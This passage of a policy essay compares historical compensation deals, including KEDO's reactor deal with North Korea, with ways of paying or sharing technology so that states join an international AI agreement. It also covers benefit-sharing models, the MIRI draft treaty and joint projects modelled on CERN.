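The United States made a similar but much more complicated deal with North Korea in 1994. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme, which could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, it would get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons. Until the first reactor was ready, it would also get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, according to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium that the United States, South Korea and Japan set up to deliver the reactors and oil.

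The members took until 1998 to agree on who would pay for the reactors. Modern Power Systems reported the result:

| Member | Contribution | Share of the $4.6 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70 percent of the cost | $3.22 billion |
| Japan | Fixed sum | $1 billion |
| European Union | $70 million over five years | Less than 2 percent |
| United States | The fuel oil | Not part of the reactor budget |

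The shares reflected the countries' interests as well as their wealth. South Korea faced the greatest danger, wanted a leading role in any opening to the North, and would supply the reactor design and the main contractor, so much of its money would return to its own industry. Because Japan's contribution was fixed, South Korea would also bear most of any cost overrun. The contributions left roughly $300 million of the budget uncovered. The reactors were formally a loan, which North Korea would repay without interest over 20 years after they were finished.

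The work soon fell behind schedule. The target date for the first reactor was 2003, but KEDO poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Japan briefly suspended its support in 1998 after North Korea fired a missile over its territory. Congress disliked paying for the oil, and deliveries were often late. North Korea resisted the inspections required before KEDO could deliver the reactors' key nuclear parts.

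In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its old reactor and withdrew from the treaty that bans the spread of nuclear weapons. The last KEDO workers left the site on 8 January 2006 (Brookings 2006), and KEDO formally ended the project on 31 May. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

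South Korea had spent $1.146 billion on the reactors, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*. It also agreed to pay the estimated $200 million to $300 million needed to close the project, much of it for penalties and payments to contractors. North Korea refused to return the construction equipment, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *The end of KEDO and “nuclear” energy* (2006). South Korea and Japan wrote off their losses and kept the parts they had not delivered, such as the reactors' control room (Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal*).

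In return for the money, North Korea produced no plutonium at its main site for eight years. The freeze cost less than $200 million a year, counting South Korea's spending on the reactors and about $400 million in total from the United States. That was cheap compared with a war or a larger North Korean arsenal. But when the deal collapsed, North Korea could restart its reactor within months.

### Holding out, and paying before or after

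A state that expects to be paid for joining an agreement has a reason to delay. The United States first offered Ukraine $175 million to help dismantle its nuclear weapons, then doubled the offer in March 1994. Ukraine's delay also reflected real costs and security fears, but other governments could see that the offer had grown while it waited.

The Multilateral Fund limits this problem by setting prices in advance. A country that waits won't get a higher rate per kilogram for its refrigerator factories, and any new factories it builds in the meantime may be ineligible. The deal with North Korea was a one-off, so its partners had no standard price to point to. One-off deals are easier to tailor to a recipient's needs, but they also make it easier for the recipient to hold out for more.

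The timing of a payment matters as much as the amount. Suppose restraint costs a recipient 10 and the payer offers 12. If the payer pays everything first, the recipient can break its promise and keep 12 instead of netting 2. If the payer waits until the end, it can refuse to pay and leave the recipient with a loss of 10. Splitting the payment into 12 monthly instalments limits how much either side can lose in any one month. Instalments work less well near the end, when the recipient has few payments left to lose.

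The Multilateral Fund pays countries in instalments, and a country must report how it used one instalment before requesting the next. Because governments keep renewing the fund, countries have also usually been able to expect more money. Paying too early can waste money. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to destroy Russian rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel for space launches.

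KEDO's main payment, the reactors, could not be divided so easily, because an unfinished reactor produces no electricity. North Korea was supposed to keep its freeze for years before getting them, and each delay gave it more reason to doubt that they would come. The oil was better suited to instalments, but it was worth far less than the reactors.

Some promises are unreliable no matter when each party has to act. Ukraine gave up its last nuclear warheads in 1996, partly in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014, and Ukraine could not get the warheads back. Other states will remember this if asked to give up a source of military power.

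### How AI compares

| | Ozone | Soviet weapons | North Korea | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties that matter most | Dozens of producers and users | The US and four successor states | One recipient, three main payers | The US and China |
| Substitute | Other chemicals, often cheap | Not needed for surplus weapons | Electricity, but not security | Safer models, possibly slower or dearer |
| What inspectors can count | Tonnes produced and traded | Missiles, silos, submarines | Known reactors, but not hidden enrichment | Chips, but not better algorithms |
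| Military value | Low | High, but Russia kept enough to deter attack | High | High |

Having only two leading countries makes an AI agreement easier to negotiate but also removes much of the advantage of payments. The United States and China are both rich and both want to lead, so they resemble Barrett's identical countries more than the donors and recipients of the Multilateral Fund. Payments should be more useful for bringing in countries further behind, which have less to lose by holding back and more to gain from access to AI. A trade restriction could also be effective because chip-making is concentrated in a few companies, but the threat of one may weaken as China builds its own supply chain.

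Finding substitutes is a bigger difficulty for AI. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a country that accepts a less capable AI system may fall behind in science, business and war. Factory owners who converted their plants lost little to competitors because everyone else was converting too. A common rule on AI would offer similar protection, but a single hidden project might give a state a decisive lead.

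Inspectors can count chips, much as they count missiles or tonnes of CFCs, but they may miss what a state does outside the sites they inspect. In North Korea, they could see that the plutonium reactor was idle, but not that the country was pursuing uranium enrichment elsewhere.

The military comparison is also discouraging. The United States paid Russia to scrap weapons it could spare, but Russia kept its nuclear deterrent. A pause in frontier AI development would require states to give up something they may regard as essential to their security, which is closer to what KEDO asked of North Korea. It would also be as easy to reverse as North Korea's freeze, since a country that keeps its chips and researchers can resume training at any time. Destroying chips would be harder to reverse, like cutting up a submarine, but it would be expensive. The Colossus 1 data centre alone cost about 18 times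 what the Defense Department's programme requested for the former Soviet Union in 2013.

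## Paying states to join an AI agreement, and joint projects

The ozone treaty's fund gives poorer countries mostly money. The countries that lead in AI could also offer the technology, which may be more valuable than money to a country that is unlikely to build it alone.

### What a leading state could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a GovAI report, sorts what a leading state or company could offer into three categories: the resources that go into AI (such as compute, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. Many supporters of benefit sharing mainly want to help poorer countries grow their economies or develop their own AI. Others see it as a bargaining tool. A leading state could reserve the benefits for countries that adopt common safety standards, or use them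 to reduce how much a country loses by coming second in the AI race.

The strategic argument is strongest when a benefit is worth much more to the recipient than it costs the giver. Suppose restraint would cost a country 3 units a year, and access to a leading model would be worth 5 to it but cost the leader only 1 to provide. The country gains 2 a year by accepting access in exchange for restraint. If the leader values that restraint at 2 a year, it gains by offering access but would lose by offering cash, because the country would need at least 3.

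Some offers would also shift the balance of power. A country that gives up its own frontier AI programme may want a copy of the leading country's model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or a veto over how that country uses its most powerful systems. A smaller country might settle for military protection or better defences against cyberattacks.

An offer can backfire if it helps the recipient build or misuse dangerous AI, or if the payer can't take it back when the recipient cheats.

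| Offer | Could it spread dangerous capability? | Can the payer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or a share of profits | Indirectly, if the recipient buys chips | Only future payments |
| Chips in the recipient's country | Yes | Not easily, unless the chips have a remote lock |
| Compute in the payer's data centres | Yes, if nobody checks its use | Yes |
| Monitored access to a model | Somewhat, through misuse or copying | Yes |
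| Model weights or training methods | Yes | No |
| Safety techniques | Usually little | No |
| Security guarantees | No | Yes, but this could start a crisis |

Monitored access does fairly well on both tests. The payer can offer an older model or one limited to medical work, block dangerous requests, and limit how many copies run at once. But a recipient can still use a model's answers to train its own model, as Chinese labs have done with American models.

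The power to withdraw a benefit deters cheating only if the recipient expects the benefit to last long enough. In the example, the country gains 2 a year from the deal. If it could gain 8 by cheating before the leader noticed and cut off its access, it would be better off complying only if it expected the deal to last more than four years.

Safety techniques make a poor reward for compliance, since the leader can't take them back and usually wants its rivals to use them regardless of whether they comply. They may still be worth sharing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that sharing them would signal a wish to avoid a race, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union locks for nuclear weapons.

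*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from Oxford, includes the first test in its definition of benefit sharing, which is fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It is mainly meant to be fair to countries that might otherwise miss out. A government that wanted to use benefit sharing to secure restraint would also have to decide what each recipient must do in return.

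### Sharing technology with a rival that stops racing

A leader might do better to share technology than to pay cash, even when the technology helps its rival. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explain why with a model of two countries, one of which starts a certain number of discoveries ahead. Each round of the game goes as follows:

1. Each country decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
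2. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident or other harm that hurts both countries.
3. The country that is ahead can share some of its discoveries.

A discovery brings in a fixed amount every round. A country that has it alone keeps the whole amount, and two countries that both have it split the amount equally. Each advance at the frontier also has a chance of producing transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a prize every round and the loser takes a loss.

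Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the deal ends and the race resumes.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery each round, and a discovery is worth 0.9 a round. A country's research causes expected accident losses of 0.25 to itself and the same to its rival. If the laggard drops out, it saves the 1 it would have spent on research, and both countries avoid the 0.25 in expected losses from that research. The laggard also learns as fast, on average, as it would have by itself. Each discovery that the leader hands over lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 a round, but the leader is now certain to win the final prize.

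Whether both countries accept depends on the gap between them:

| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts | Refuses | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Deal |
| 3 or more | Refuses | Accepts | Race |

A laggard only one discovery behind would rather try to win. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

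The effect appears only under some conditions. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own or accepts a deal. If they are worth too much, both countries race whatever the gap. High stakes can make the leader more willing to share. In the example, the penalty for losing the race is 4 per round. When Stafford and Trager lowered it to 1, the laggard was willing to drop out at any gap, but the leader had so little to fear from a race that it would never share.

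Cash payments have a different weakness. The laggard learns nothing while it is out of the race, so the gap widens and its threat to return becomes less serious. Suppose it could still race effectively when four discoveries behind, but not five. Once the gap reaches four, the laggard knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it returns to the race. The leader expects this and stops paying at a gap of three, and by the same reasoning the deal may never begin. A single large payment doesn't solve this, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

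Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager found that this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. When discoveries are rare, cash can work too, because the laggard expects the payments to continue for a long time, and in some cases only cash works.

The deal can also hold when monitoring is imperfect. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, but the laggard may still comply if transformative AI is far away or accidents would do serious harm. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to hand one over at fixed intervals. A leader that is unlucky in its research may then have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell whether it is cheating.

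### What nuclear technology adds to the case

Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. The first American and Soviet drafts focused on stopping the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would make their inferior position permanent, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. By 1968 the two superpowers had added promises to share civilian nuclear technology.

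About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo weapons, is one explanation, but alliances and security guarantees also played a part. One historian, Dane Swango, denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint. Evidence also suggests that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty makes it less likely. The risk that peaceful help will be misused may be greater with AI, because the same general model can help run a hospital or plan a cyberattack.

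The model is also limited as a guide to AI policy because it doesn't restrict the leader, which continues its research until it reaches transformative AI. Removing the laggard from the race reduces the pressure on the leader to cut corners, but that may not be enough if the leader's own system is the main danger. Laggards also have a perverse incentive under the model. A country three discoveries behind gets no offer, so it might speed up until it is threatening enough to be worth paying. It is hard to say who would qualify today because nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries a lag of several months represents.

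### Funding and benefits in the draft superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, proposes restrictions on states that lead in AI as well as those that trail. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, less than some existing models used. Members would have 120 days to move any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored sites.

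The members of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would pay for the regular budget. The draft leaves the Council to decide how its members split the cost. Since the Council acts by consensus, either country could block the budget.

None of the 15 articles compensates a state for lost revenue, idle chips or a weaker strategic position. Compensation comes up only in the commentary, and mostly for individuals and companies. For example, the US government would have to pay the owners of any chips it seized. The commentary also suggests incentives for researchers who lose their jobs, like the payments to former Soviet weapons scientists. It discusses rewards for whistleblowers too, but notes that other states may see these as paying citizens to betray their country.

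The Council could still use the budget to even out unequal burdens. Suppose inspections cost $1 billion a year, and one of the two countries also spends $300 million more than the other on its own compliance. Their total costs would be equal if that country paid $350 million of the inspection costs and the other paid $650 million.

Other states would join mainly for access to chips and for security. Under the draft, sales of AI chips to members would be approved by default, and sales to everyone else would be refused by default. Members could keep running existing AI systems under supervision. The commentary suggests that the coalition could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using models online. Like the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty, these measures would put states that stay out at a disadvantage without requiring large payments.

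A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. This lets the coalition withdraw the benefits on paper, but a country with the chips on its own soil could refuse to hand them over. The commentary mentions stronger options, including remote kill switches and chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, but the draft doesn't require them.

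### CERN's contribution rule

States could go further and pay for one AI project together. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its founding convention bases each member's contribution on its average net national income over the latest three years with available figures. Net national income is roughly what a country's residents earn in a year, minus the wear on equipment and buildings. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total.

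If three countries with net national incomes of $4 trillion, $3 trillion and $2 trillion shared a budget of $9 billion by this rule, they would pay $4 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion. A country's share doesn't depend on how many of its scientists use the laboratory. Each member has one vote on the governing council, whatever it contributes. Associate members can pay as little as a tenth of the full contribution, but they have fewer rights.

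This arrangement suits physics well because CERN publishes its results and does no military work. A member loses little when another member learns about a new particle. An AI project would produce a model that could give its owners a commercial or military advantage, so its members would also have to agree on who may use the model, who may modify it, and what a member may take with it if it leaves.

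### The Oxford blueprint

In November 2025, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, which proposes a joint project for "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and compute but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The blueprint doesn't list the project's members. Many of its examples come from Europe, and its 29 contributors also include people at institutions in Canada and South Korea and a former scientific adviser to the Indian government.

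The blueprint projects the cost of staying at the frontier from past growth rates:

| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures are for single projects, not annual budgets, and a leading lab may carry out several such projects in a year. They may also be too low. The blueprint quotes a 2024 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. The projected cluster for 2028 alone would cost more than CERN's members contribute in ten years. Under CERN's rule, the three countries in the example would pay about $9.2 billion, $6.9 billion and $4.6 billion for it.

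Abecassis and colleagues mention CERN's proportional contributions as a possible guide but don't set a formula. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they put in. The project would have a few central sites and use computing centres in several countries. Member states would oversee it but leave daily decisions to appointed managers, because reaching a consensus on everything would be too slow. Countries that didn't want full membership could join as research partners.

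It is uncertain whether the project could reach the frontier. The blueprint depends on five large European computing centres, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. At that minimum, they would hold about 2.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. In November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Most of the chips would come from American companies, so the US government could probably delay the project by restricting exports.

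Abecassis and colleagues also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many are available, because it would include a Canadian who has spent 20 years at an American company. They argue more convincingly that clever methods can partly replace spending, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models were somewhat weaker than the best but much cheaper to build.

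### Does a joint project remove a racer or add one?

A joint project reduces the number of competitors if it replaces two projects that would otherwise compete at the frontier. If American and Chinese developers truly merged their work, neither country would lose its position to the other by slowing down. The blueprint, however, argues that no bridge power can sustain a frontier programme alone. If so, a successful joint project among bridge powers would add a competitor.

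An extra competitor would make every lab less willing to wait. In Gan's model, the hurdle for one more month of delay is 8.3 percent with three equal labs. If the prize and the value of a losing lab stay the same, the same formulas give about 5 percent for two labs and 10.6 percent for four. A newcomer well behind the others would have a smaller effect than an equal fourth lab.

The newcomer's position matters in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model too. In the earlier example, the leader was 0.2 ahead and chose a safety level of 0.4. A joint project that trailed the leader by 0.1 would cut the leader's safety level to 0.2, while one that trailed by 0.3 wouldn't change it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another GovAI study of technology races, finds that a laggard that isn't very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A project that pools compute and talent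 to close the gap could make such restraint less likely.

Abecassis and colleagues expect their project to improve safety in other ways. It wouldn't have to make a quick profit, so it could concentrate on reliable systems. If the best researchers preferred to work there, private labs might have to become more careful about safety to keep them. It would also give its members more influence over international rules. These effects are possible, but a government that had spent $20 billion to catch up might be reluctant to pause just as it succeeded. The members could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start to accept any limit the United States and China accepted, or by working only on systems well behind the frontier.

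### Why the parties may refuse

A leading state may see no need to pay others to join. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in a summary of the GovAI report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times and that access to advanced models is getting cheaper. A country can therefore get many of AI's benefits without promising anything. The United States, which controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute according to the blueprint, may also believe that most countries are too far behind to threaten it. It has more reason to pay countries whose cooperation it needs, such as the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

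Recipients may doubt that the payments will last, because a leader whose AI gave it overwhelming economic and military power could break its promises without fearing the consequences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends looking at soft commitments to share benefits, because hard ones are "likely technically infeasible". Payments in instalments, money in escrow and a record of kept promises would help at first. A laggard could also pause its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the leader stopped paying. But these safeguards protect the laggard only while it can catch up or the leader has something to lose. A copy of the model weights would be harder to take away, but sharing it would also spread the capability that the agreement was meant to contain.

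Middle powers may also want their own AI capability more than compensation. The blueprint warns that a country relying on foreign models could lose access to them, and that the provider could steal its data or build in values it doesn't share. Remote cut-off makes monitored access safe for the payer, but it also gives the recipient a reason to build its own system. Dennis and colleagues list the use of benefits for coercion as one of the main problems with benefit sharing.

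As a compromise, a joint body could decide when to cut off a country's access, so that the leading country couldn't do so during an unrelated trade dispute. The recipient could also host enough chips to run approved models but not to train new ones. This would protect its hospitals and public services from a sudden cut-off but wouldn't give the country an AI industry of its own. Bridge powers might agree to shelve a joint frontier project in exchange for this arrangement.
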